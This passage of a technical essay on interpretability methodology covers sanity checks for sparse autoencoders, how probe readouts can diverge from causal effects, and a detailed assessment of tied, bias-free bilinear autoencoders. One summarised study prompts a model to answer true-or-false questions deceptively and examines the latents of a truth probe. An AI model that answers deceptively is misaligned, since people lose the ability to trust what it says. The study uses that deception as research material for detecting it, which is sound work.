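For SAEs, a comparable control fixes part of the dictionary at random values. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained three such baselines on Gemma-2-2B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). One froze the decoder vectors at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder vectors. The third, which they call soft-frozen, let each decoder vector move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at 0.8 or above.

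The soft-frozen SAEs came close to the fully trained ones. In one comparison, their reconstruction explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for the fully trained SAEs. In another, their autointerp score was 0.88, compared with 0.90. They did as well or better on RAVEL, which tests editing one fact without disturbing others. But the soft-frozen latents could still learn a good deal, because a decoder vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that value.

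The fully frozen baselines explained only 58 to 60 per cent of the variance and scored about 0.6 on RAVEL, where trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74. Yet when a classifier could use only the best latent, an SAE with a frozen random decoder scored 0.70, the same as the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance.

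Freezing the decoder at random values constrains an SAE much more than tying the decoder to the encoder. If frozen and trained SAEs score about the same on a benchmark, equal scores for a full and a simplified SAE on that benchmark are almost no evidence about the effect of the simplification. Equal scores on RAVEL are stronger evidence, because the frozen SAE scores lower than the trained one there.

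SAEs that explain the same share of variance can recover very different shares of the underlying features. Korznikov and colleagues also planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent.

### Readout and causal effect

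A simplified tool can match the full tool's scores but point away from the direction the network uses, as the earlier example of a probe retrained without its bias showed. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an even simpler example, in which an activation has two entries that are always equal, (x, x), and the network's output depends only on the second. A probe on the first entry predicts the output perfectly, but changing that entry doesn't affect the output.

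A constraint can move a probe from one solution to another that gives the same scores. Suppose the full probe has w = (0, 1), and we simplify it by adding a small penalty on the length of w. The shortest vector that gives the same scores is (0.5, 0.5), so training will settle very near it. Both probes score x on every activation, but adding the full probe's vector to an activation raises the output by 1, compared with 0.5 for the simplified probe's vector.

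An ablation test would miss this difference, because removing the component along either vector reduces the output to zero. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating a single direction also fails to test necessity. In the example, removing the component along (0, 1) leaves (x, 0), so a newly trained probe could still recover x from the first entry.

Two probes give the same scores, up to a constant, whenever their vectors differ only in directions along which the data never vary. Steering can still push activations in those directions, and we can't predict from the scores how the network will respond. Similarly, two SAE latents with identical encoders fire on the same tokens, but steering with them may have different effects because it uses the decoder vector, which tying or a norm penalty may have changed.

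Guo and colleagues measured how well readouts predict the effects of interventions in four language models. When they switched off single latents, predictions from the model's gradients had the right sign in 91 to 97 per cent of cases where the output changed, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for predictions from a linear probe. The probe scored far below chance partly because they counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe used only the last token, so it predicted no change for any latent that fired only on earlier tokens.

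Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, started with a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, then ranked an SAE's latents once by how closely the decoder vector aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to the latent. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 latents. They then removed 16 latents at a time.

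| Latents removed | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive by gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The latents most aligned with the probe shifted the probe's score three times as much as those high on both lists, but changed half as many answers. Selecting latents by both the probe's weights and how strongly each latent fired gave the largest effect on both measures, so the probe helped find latents that drive behaviour, although its weights alone were a poor guide. The changed answers were not more honest, since 86 of the 90 changes in one run were from "True" to "False". The study covers one main probe, one layer and one SAE.

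Someone who plans to steer with a simplified tool should test the same intervention with both the original and simplified versions, using edits of the same length and a random direction as a control. The test should use the strength they plan to steer with. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, gradient predictions worked well for small steps, but at five times a latent's highest observed value, most were off by more than half the actual effect.

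### Simplified networks on unfamiliar data

Two versions can also agree on familiar text but disagree on other text. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found this pattern in small transformers. They trained two-layer models to close brackets in sequences such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the second layer's attention, which compares a query vector for the current token with a key vector for each earlier token to select which tokens to draw information from.

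Two of the simplifications were fitted to 1,000 training sequences. One kept only the main directions in which the keys and queries varied, and the other replaced each key and query with the nearest of a few typical vectors. The third, one-hot attention, needed no data because it gave all the attention to the highest-scoring token.

With only four directions left, the simplified model almost always made the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly, their predictions often differed. With eight directions, the simplified model also did poorly on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. The version with one-hot attention matched the original except on deeper nesting, where the original was about 75 per cent accurate and the one-hot version was slightly better.

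Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models trained on Java code. When they reduced the number of directions in one attention head at a time, agreement with the original fell more on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The worst case was a head that seemed to copy earlier words. After they simplified it, agreement on repeated words was 75 per cent in Java and as low as 61 per cent in the other languages. They suggest that the directions with the most variance are enough for easy cases, but that unfamiliar cases can depend on directions with less variance.

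These results apply only partly to simplified tools. A simplified network is meant to predict what the original will do, so its predictions are wrong wherever its output differs from the original's, even if it closes brackets more accurately. But a probe for French is meant to detect French, so a simplified version that does this better than the full probe on new text is an improvement.

The explanation about variance probably carries over to SAEs, since training rewards them most for reconstructing high-variance directions. A tighter constraint could make an SAE drop weak features that matter only on unusual text. Bias-free probes can also fail on new text if the constant they use as a threshold changes, as in the earlier example of prose and code. The results apply most directly when a researcher runs the network on an SAE's reconstructions, because the SAE is then part of a simplified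 network.

To test for such gaps, a researcher can exclude whole kinds of text, such as verse and French typed without accents, from both versions' training data. If the versions disagree much more on these than on ordinary held-out text, the researcher can check both against labels for the excluded text to see which is wrong.

### When the checks disagree

Two checks can give different results because they test different claims. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) separates claims that SAE features are recoverable, interpretable, faithful to the model's mechanism or useful for changing behaviour, and says each needs its own tests. The check that counts should be the one that tests the claim in the construct statement. For example, if the tool is meant for steering, high accuracy can't make up for poor steering.

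Campbell and Fiske offer three explanations for why two methods might disagree about the same claim: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait isn't a single thing. In the third case, for example, a French latent may detect French text while the probe detects that the model is about to write French. Labelling the two properties separately should then resolve the disagreement.

Conflicting benchmark rankings are weaker evidence. Chanin found that rankings from different metrics had a correlation of 0.44 when the SAEs were very different, but only 0.08 when they were similar. A simplified SAE may well be similar to the full one, so the metrics could rank the two in opposite orders because of noise alone.

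| Result | Possible causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The two SAEs agree with each other but not with the probe | A nuisance affects both SAEs, or the probe uses a shortcut | Correlate latents for unrelated concepts, and retrain the probe on labels shuffled within each source |
| Both versions detect the concept, but only one steers the network | Their directions differ where the data don't vary, or the edits differ in size | Match the edits' lengths and measure the change in output |
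| The versions agree on familiar text only | One depends on something specific to the training text | Label some of the new text and compare each version's errors |
| Benchmarks rank the versions in different orders | Noise, or metrics that test different claims | Train more seeds, and keep only metrics on which a frozen SAE does clearly worse |

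## A worked assessment: the bilinear autoencoder

The bilinear autoencoder is a variant of the SAE that multiplies pairs of linear readings instead of applying thresholds. Its designers tied the decoder to the encoder and left out the bias terms. They reported that the tying made almost no difference, so the tool is a good test case for the steps described so far. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) presented it as a tool that researchers can analyse from its weights alone. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) extended the design and applied it to Qwen 3.5, a newer open language model. Here the published tool is the simplified version, and the full version is the same autoencoder with a separate decoder and bias terms.

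### Products instead of thresholds

An ordinary latent takes one dot product with the activation and then applies a threshold. A bilinear latent takes two dot products and multiplies them:

z = (l·x)(r·x)

Training sets the vectors l and r. With l = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1), for example, the latent's value is x₁x₂, which is 6 for the activation (2, 3) and 0 for (2, 0). A product can therefore detect two features that occur together. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) reports this in a small language model whose layers multiply readings in the same way. One layer combined a negation feature with a negative-sentiment feature to favour positive words such as "good", and neither feature was enough alone.

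An ordinary SAE reconstructs x. The bilinear autoencoder reconstructs every product of two entries of x, which for two entries are x₁², x₁x₂, x₂x₁ and x₂². Each latent is a weighted sum of these products, and the decoder uses the same weights to add the latent's value back to them. If X is the list of products and B has one row of weights per latent, then

z = BX

reconstruction = Bᵀz = BᵀBX

The transpose in the second line is the tied decoder. An activation of 1,024 numbers has more than a million products, but training can compute the squared error without writing them out:

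error = zᵀKz − 2z·z + |x|⁴

Here |x| is the activation's length, and K holds the overlap between each pair of latents, (lᵢ·lⱼ)(rᵢ·rⱼ).

Adding two latents gives another quadratic formula, whose weights are the sums of the two latents' weights. A researcher can therefore combine latents, or measure how similar they are, without running any text through the network. The 2026 version uses this to build latents from several products, and has three variants. An atomic latent is a single product, a composite latent is a weighted sum of about 16 products on average, and a quadratic latent can use all 16,384 products.

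### The Hoyer penalty

Without a threshold, almost every latent has a nonzero value on every token. To make latents selective, Dooms and Gauderis penalise a quantity called the Hoyer density, which they compute for each latent over a batch of n tokens:

density = (‖z‖₁ / ‖z‖₂ − 1) / (√n − 1)

In this formula, z is the list of one latent's values on the n tokens, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values, and ‖z‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A latent with the values (3, 0, 0, 0) on four tokens has density 0, and one with (3, 3, 3, 3) has density 1. Scaling all the values equally doesn't change the density, so training can't reduce the penalty by shrinking them, as it can with an L1 penalty.

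The 2026 version first subtracts a learned offset from each latent's values. The values (5, 5, 5, 9) have density 0.92, but an offset of 5 turns them into (0, 0, 0, 4), with density 0. The penalty therefore favours latents that stay at one level on most tokens, whatever that level is. The offset appears only in the penalty, so unlike an ordinary bias term, it doesn't enter the latent's value or the reconstruction.

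The penalty also favours rare features. A latent that is 1 on a fraction f of tokens and 0 on the rest has a density of about √f, which is 0.1 for a feature on 1 per cent of tokens and 0.5 for one on 25 per cent. Splitting a common feature can therefore reduce the training loss, even if the network represents it as a single feature.

### What a quadratic latent detects

A bilinear latent has no receptive field until someone chooses a cut-off τ. If l and r are the same vector w, the value is (w·x)², so the latent fires when w·x is above √τ or below −√τ. These are two half-spaces on opposite sides of the origin. A composite latent with the value x₁² + x₂² fires outside a circle, and one with x₁² − x₂² fires in a region bounded by a hyperbola. In more dimensions, the boundaries become ellipsoids and hyperboloids. Reversing the signs gives latents that fire inside an ellipsoid.

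Regions with quadratic boundaries can isolate concepts that a half-space can't. Suppose one outer cluster in Hindupur and colleagues' six-cluster experiment is centred at (3, 0) and the inner cluster opposite it is centred at (−1, 0). The ellipse x₁² + 10x₂² < 5 contains the centre of that inner cluster and none of the other five centres. A quadratic latent could therefore pick out the inner cluster, though nobody has tested whether training would produce such a latent.

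Dooms and colleagues also prove that squared latents are far more selective than linear ones. For random activations of length 1 in 1,024 dimensions, a squared reading exceeds 0.5 about 10⁵⁶ times less often than a linear reading. But the proof applies the same cut-off to both, and a squared reading exceeds 0.5 only when the linear reading is above 0.71 or below −0.71. With equivalent cut-offs, 0.25 for the squared reading and 0.5 for the linear one, the squared latent fires twice as often because it fires on both positive and negative readings.

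The latents can capture curved shapes, but they lose the activation's sign. Changing an activation x to −x flips the sign of both dot products, so their product stays the same. Suppose the only nonzero entry of an activation is s, which is positive for praise and negative for criticism. Then no latent or combination of latents can distinguish s = 2 from s = −2. Dooms and colleagues see this as an advantage when a network uses both ends of a direction for one concept, because an ordinary SAE would need two latents for it.

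How much is lost depends on where the activations lie. If they all have the form (2, s), the latent with l = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1) has the value 2s, which recovers the sign of s. The mirror image (−2, −s) would get the same value, but no such activation occurs. As with bias-free probes, the constant first coordinate can also supply a threshold. Subtracting the average activation before training removes this constant, so both the sign and the threshold are lost.

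### Putting the bias terms back

A general quadratic formula has three parts:

q(x) = xᵀWx + k·x + c

The bilinear autoencoder has only the quadratic term, xᵀWx, with no linear term or constant. Neuroscientists use quadratic formulas to model cells, and *Learning quadratic receptive fields from neural responses to natural stimuli* (Rajan, Marre and Tkačik, 2012) describes cases with and without the other two terms. A model of a complex cell in the visual cortex needs only the quadratic term, because the cell responds to a pattern regardless of its phase. The paper's simulated neuron that adapts to contrast also has a linear term and a constant.

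The missing terms matter for a concept that lies away from the origin. A score that is positive only inside a circle of radius 1 around (3, 0) is

1 − (x₁ − 3)² − x₂² = −x₁² − x₂² + 6x₁ − 8

Without the linear term 6x₁, any region that contains (3, 0) also contains (−3, 0). This could affect real concepts. Dooms and Gauderis show that the first digits of years form an off-centre circle. Their tool found the plane that contains the circle, but a latent restricted to that plane can't have the circle as its boundary.

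Pearce and colleagues restore the missing linear and constant terms in a bilinear layer by appending a 1 to its input. The term 6x₁ becomes 6·x₁·1, and −8 becomes −8·1·1. In an autoencoder, this means training also has to reconstruct the products x₁·1 and x₂·1, which are the activation itself, so a good reconstruction has to preserve the activation's sign. Appending 10 instead of 1 gives errors in those products 100 times the weight.

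It is unclear whether training would make good use of the extra terms. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether an image of a digit resembled either a target image or its negative. Biases helped greatly because the task requires a threshold. Without them, the network relied on patterns that generalised poorly. In their other experiments, leaving out the biases did no harm, and they report that training often fails to use the constants. Dooms and Gauderis list bias terms as future work.

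### What "negligible impact" covers

Dooms and Gauderis write that untying the weights has a "negligible impact on performance metrics", but give no figures and don't name the metrics. Elsewhere they mainly report reconstruction error and density. The 2026 paper states more specifically that tying "does not impact reconstruction". Neither paper reports whether tied and untied latents fire on the same tokens.

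Theory predicts roughly equal reconstruction with tied and untied weights, even if the latents differ. The bilinear autoencoder is linear in the products, and *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) explains that a linear autoencoder trained only to reconstruct its input learns the best subspace but not the individual directions within it. A tied autoencoder can already project onto that subspace, so untying can't lower the error. Untying does allow different latents, because for any invertible matrix A, changing the encoder from B to AB and the decoder from Bᵀ to BᵀA⁻¹ leaves the reconstruction unchanged. This result carries over only approximately to the bilinear autoencoder because of the density penalty and the restricted form of each latent.

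The same theory could justify tying. Kunin and colleagues prove that a penalty on the squared weights makes a linear autoencoder's encoder and decoder transposes of each other. If something similar happened in a bilinear autoencoder, an untied one would end up tied anyway. Neither bilinear paper lists such a penalty among its training settings.

A small example shows how the latents could differ. Suppose a parent feature adds (1, 0) to the activation and its child feature adds (0, 1). The activation is (1, 0) for the parent alone and (1, 1) for both. An untied autoencoder can reconstruct all the products perfectly with these latents:

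parent latent: value x₁² − x₂², added to x₁² only

child latent: value x₂², added to all four products

When the child is present, the parent latent is 0, so this is absorption. A tied autoencoder with composite latents can also reconstruct everything perfectly:

parent latent: value x₁²

child latent: value (2x₁x₂ + x₂²)/√3

The parent latent is now 1 in both cases, as it should be. The density penalty favours the absorbed version. If the parent occurs on 25 per cent of tokens and the child on 5 per cent, absorption lowers the parent latent's density from 0.50 to about 0.45. Tying may therefore improve this tool, but reconstruction error would not show it.

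Tying could cause errors where features overlap, though squaring changes the size of those errors. In the earlier example, where the directions for Spanish and Portuguese overlap by 0.6, a squared Spanish latent gives 0.36 instead of 0.6 for pure Portuguese, but 2.56 instead of 1.6 for a passage with both languages at strength 1.

The published latents overlap. Dooms and Gauderis measured how well latents are preserved when passed through the decoder and back through the encoder. The score would be 1 for latents of length 1 at right angles to each other, but it was about 0.8 for the densest autoencoders and 0.65 for the sparsest. Untying the encoder and decoder could therefore change the latents.

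### Results on Qwen 3.5

Dooms and colleagues trained the three variants on the even-numbered layers of the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. The quadratic variant reconstructed best, followed by the composite and then the atomic. They found the same general pattern on small Gemma and Llama models and interpret it as evidence of multidimensional structure that single products miss.

The order is weak evidence for that, because atomic latents are a special case of composite ones, which are a special case of quadratic ones. A less constrained variant should reconstruct at least as well on almost any data, if training works equally well. Training all three on random activations with the same averages and correlations as the real ones would show how much of the gap comes from the extra freedom alone.

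Most variants also reconstructed the products better than a TopK SAE did at most layers. Dooms and colleagues adjusted for the different targets, which roughly doubled the SAE's error. But the SAE could use only 32 latents per token, while the bilinear autoencoders could use all 8,192, so the two tools were not equally sparse.

At layer 18, five dimensions captured most composite latents well, while the quadratic latents spread over many more dimensions. Both variants received the same activations, so a concept's apparent dimension depends partly on the tool. Limiting a latent to about 16 products makes a low dimension likely from the start.

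Some latents are still easy to interpret. For example, one has opposite signs on the word "in" depending on whether a time or a place follows. Dooms and colleagues chose their main examples by hand, but they also show six random latents, after excluding two that were active on most tokens. Several of the six form clusters instead of a single line.

### Single latents and whole subspaces

Dooms and colleagues then compared autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the density penalty. After they matched latents one to one, individual latents had similarity scores of 15 to 50 per cent. The subspaces that the latents spanned scored above 90 per cent when the autoencoders had similar sparsity. These are subspaces of the space of products, not of the space of activations.

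Both results can be true at once. Suppose one autoencoder has the latents x₁² and x₂², and another has (x₁² + x₂²)/√2 and (x₁² − x₂²)/√2. The two autoencoders have the same BᵀB, so they reconstruct every activation identically and their subspaces are identical. But the best match between individual latents has a cosine of 0.71. Each of the first autoencoder's latents fires on a pair of half-spaces, while one of the second's fires outside a circle and the other fires in a region bounded by a hyperbola.

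The 90 per cent figure needs checking, because the 2026 paper's formula for it uses BBᵀ, which measures only how much an autoencoder's own latents overlap. Two autoencoders whose latents all have length 1 and are at right angles would score 100 per cent, even if their subspaces had nothing in common. This may be a notation error, which the published code would clear up. The 2025 paper uses BᵀB, which compares the subspaces, and reports more than 99 per cent agreement between seeds. Two random subspaces of that size would score about 3 per cent at most. Agreement was about 98 per cent between autoencoders of similar sparsity, but fell significantly between the densest and the sparsest.

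The tool's reliability depends on what it is used to measure. The subspace agreement supports claims that a layer carries certain information about pairs of entries. Dooms and Gauderis prefer the subspace view because researchers can mix bilinear latents and still analyse the result exactly. For the claim that latent 6885 detects specific years, the relevant figure is the 15 to 50 per cent, and a slightly different penalty might produce no such latent. The interactive viewer released with the 2026 paper displays latents one at a time, so its users will probably make many claims about single latents. Its labels for the most important latents come from a single, unevaluated pass by Claude.

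Claims about shapes, such as that years occupy a particular three-dimensional subspace of the activations, fall between these two. Two autoencoders could agree on their whole subspace without either having a latent for that small one, and two latents with different weights could still span the same three dimensions. The viewer already measures how much the directions of two latents overlap within one autoencoder, and using that measure between autoencoders would test the claim directly. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has gone further with block-sparse featurizers, which treat small subspaces as the basic units, and has applied them to vision models.

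### The missing experiment

| Step | Status | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| State what the tool should measure | Partly done | Explicit hypotheses about how activations break down into quadratic parts | A choice between whole subspace, small subspace and single latent |
| Derive what the constraints rule out | Partly done | Shapes of receptive fields and the loss of sign | Effects of tying and of the missing linear and constant terms |
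| Test both versions on planted features | Not done | Nothing for the autoencoder | Nested, overlapping, signed and off-centre features |
| Compare both versions on a real model | Partly done | A statement that tying leaves reconstruction unchanged | Figures, receptive fields and any test of biases |
| Test whether both versions measure alike across concepts, layers and models | Not done | Reconstruction errors for the tied version on several layers and three models | The relation between the two versions' scores in each group |
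| Check against other methods and interventions | Not done | Inspection by eye | Probes and ablations, which the 2026 paper leaves to future work |

Dooms and Gauderis acknowledge in *Bilinear Autoencoders*, a web summary of the 2025 paper, that much work remains to verify the method. The most useful next experiment would compare tied and untied composite autoencoders, each with and without an appended constant. Each autoencoder in the 2026 paper took about 15 minutes to train on one consumer graphics card, so training these four versions with five seeds each would take about five hours, or somewhat longer if untying slows training.

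Untying requires only a small change to the error formula. For atomic latents, if the decoder has its own vectors p and q, the formula becomes

error = zᵀKz − 2z·y + |x|⁴

where K now uses the decoder's vectors and yᵢ = (pᵢ·x)(qᵢ·x). Composite latents need the corresponding weighted sums. Tied and untied versions should share starting weights, and all four versions should have the same average density.

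The researcher would begin with planted data that includes a child feature that occurs in 20 per cent of its parent's cases, pairs of directions that overlap by 0.6, a feature whose sign carries meaning, and a cluster away from the origin. According to the derivations, the untied versions will show more absorption, and the versions without a constant will fail to distinguish opposite signs on centred data.

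The researcher would use layer 18 of Qwen 3.5 and label tokens for years, weekdays, French, sentiment and first letters. For each label, they would use half of the text to choose the best latent and cut-off, and the other half to measure precision and recall. They would compare the latents' small subspaces between seeds and between versions. They would then remove each chosen latent's main directions from the activations and compare the effect on the model's output with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

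Tying would count as harmless for single latents if precision and recall passed an equivalence test for every label, with a margin such as 0.02. If the latents failed that test but their small subspaces matched as well between the tied and untied versions as between seeds, the tied tool would still be suitable for finding shapes such as the circle of weekdays, but not for flagging individual tokens.
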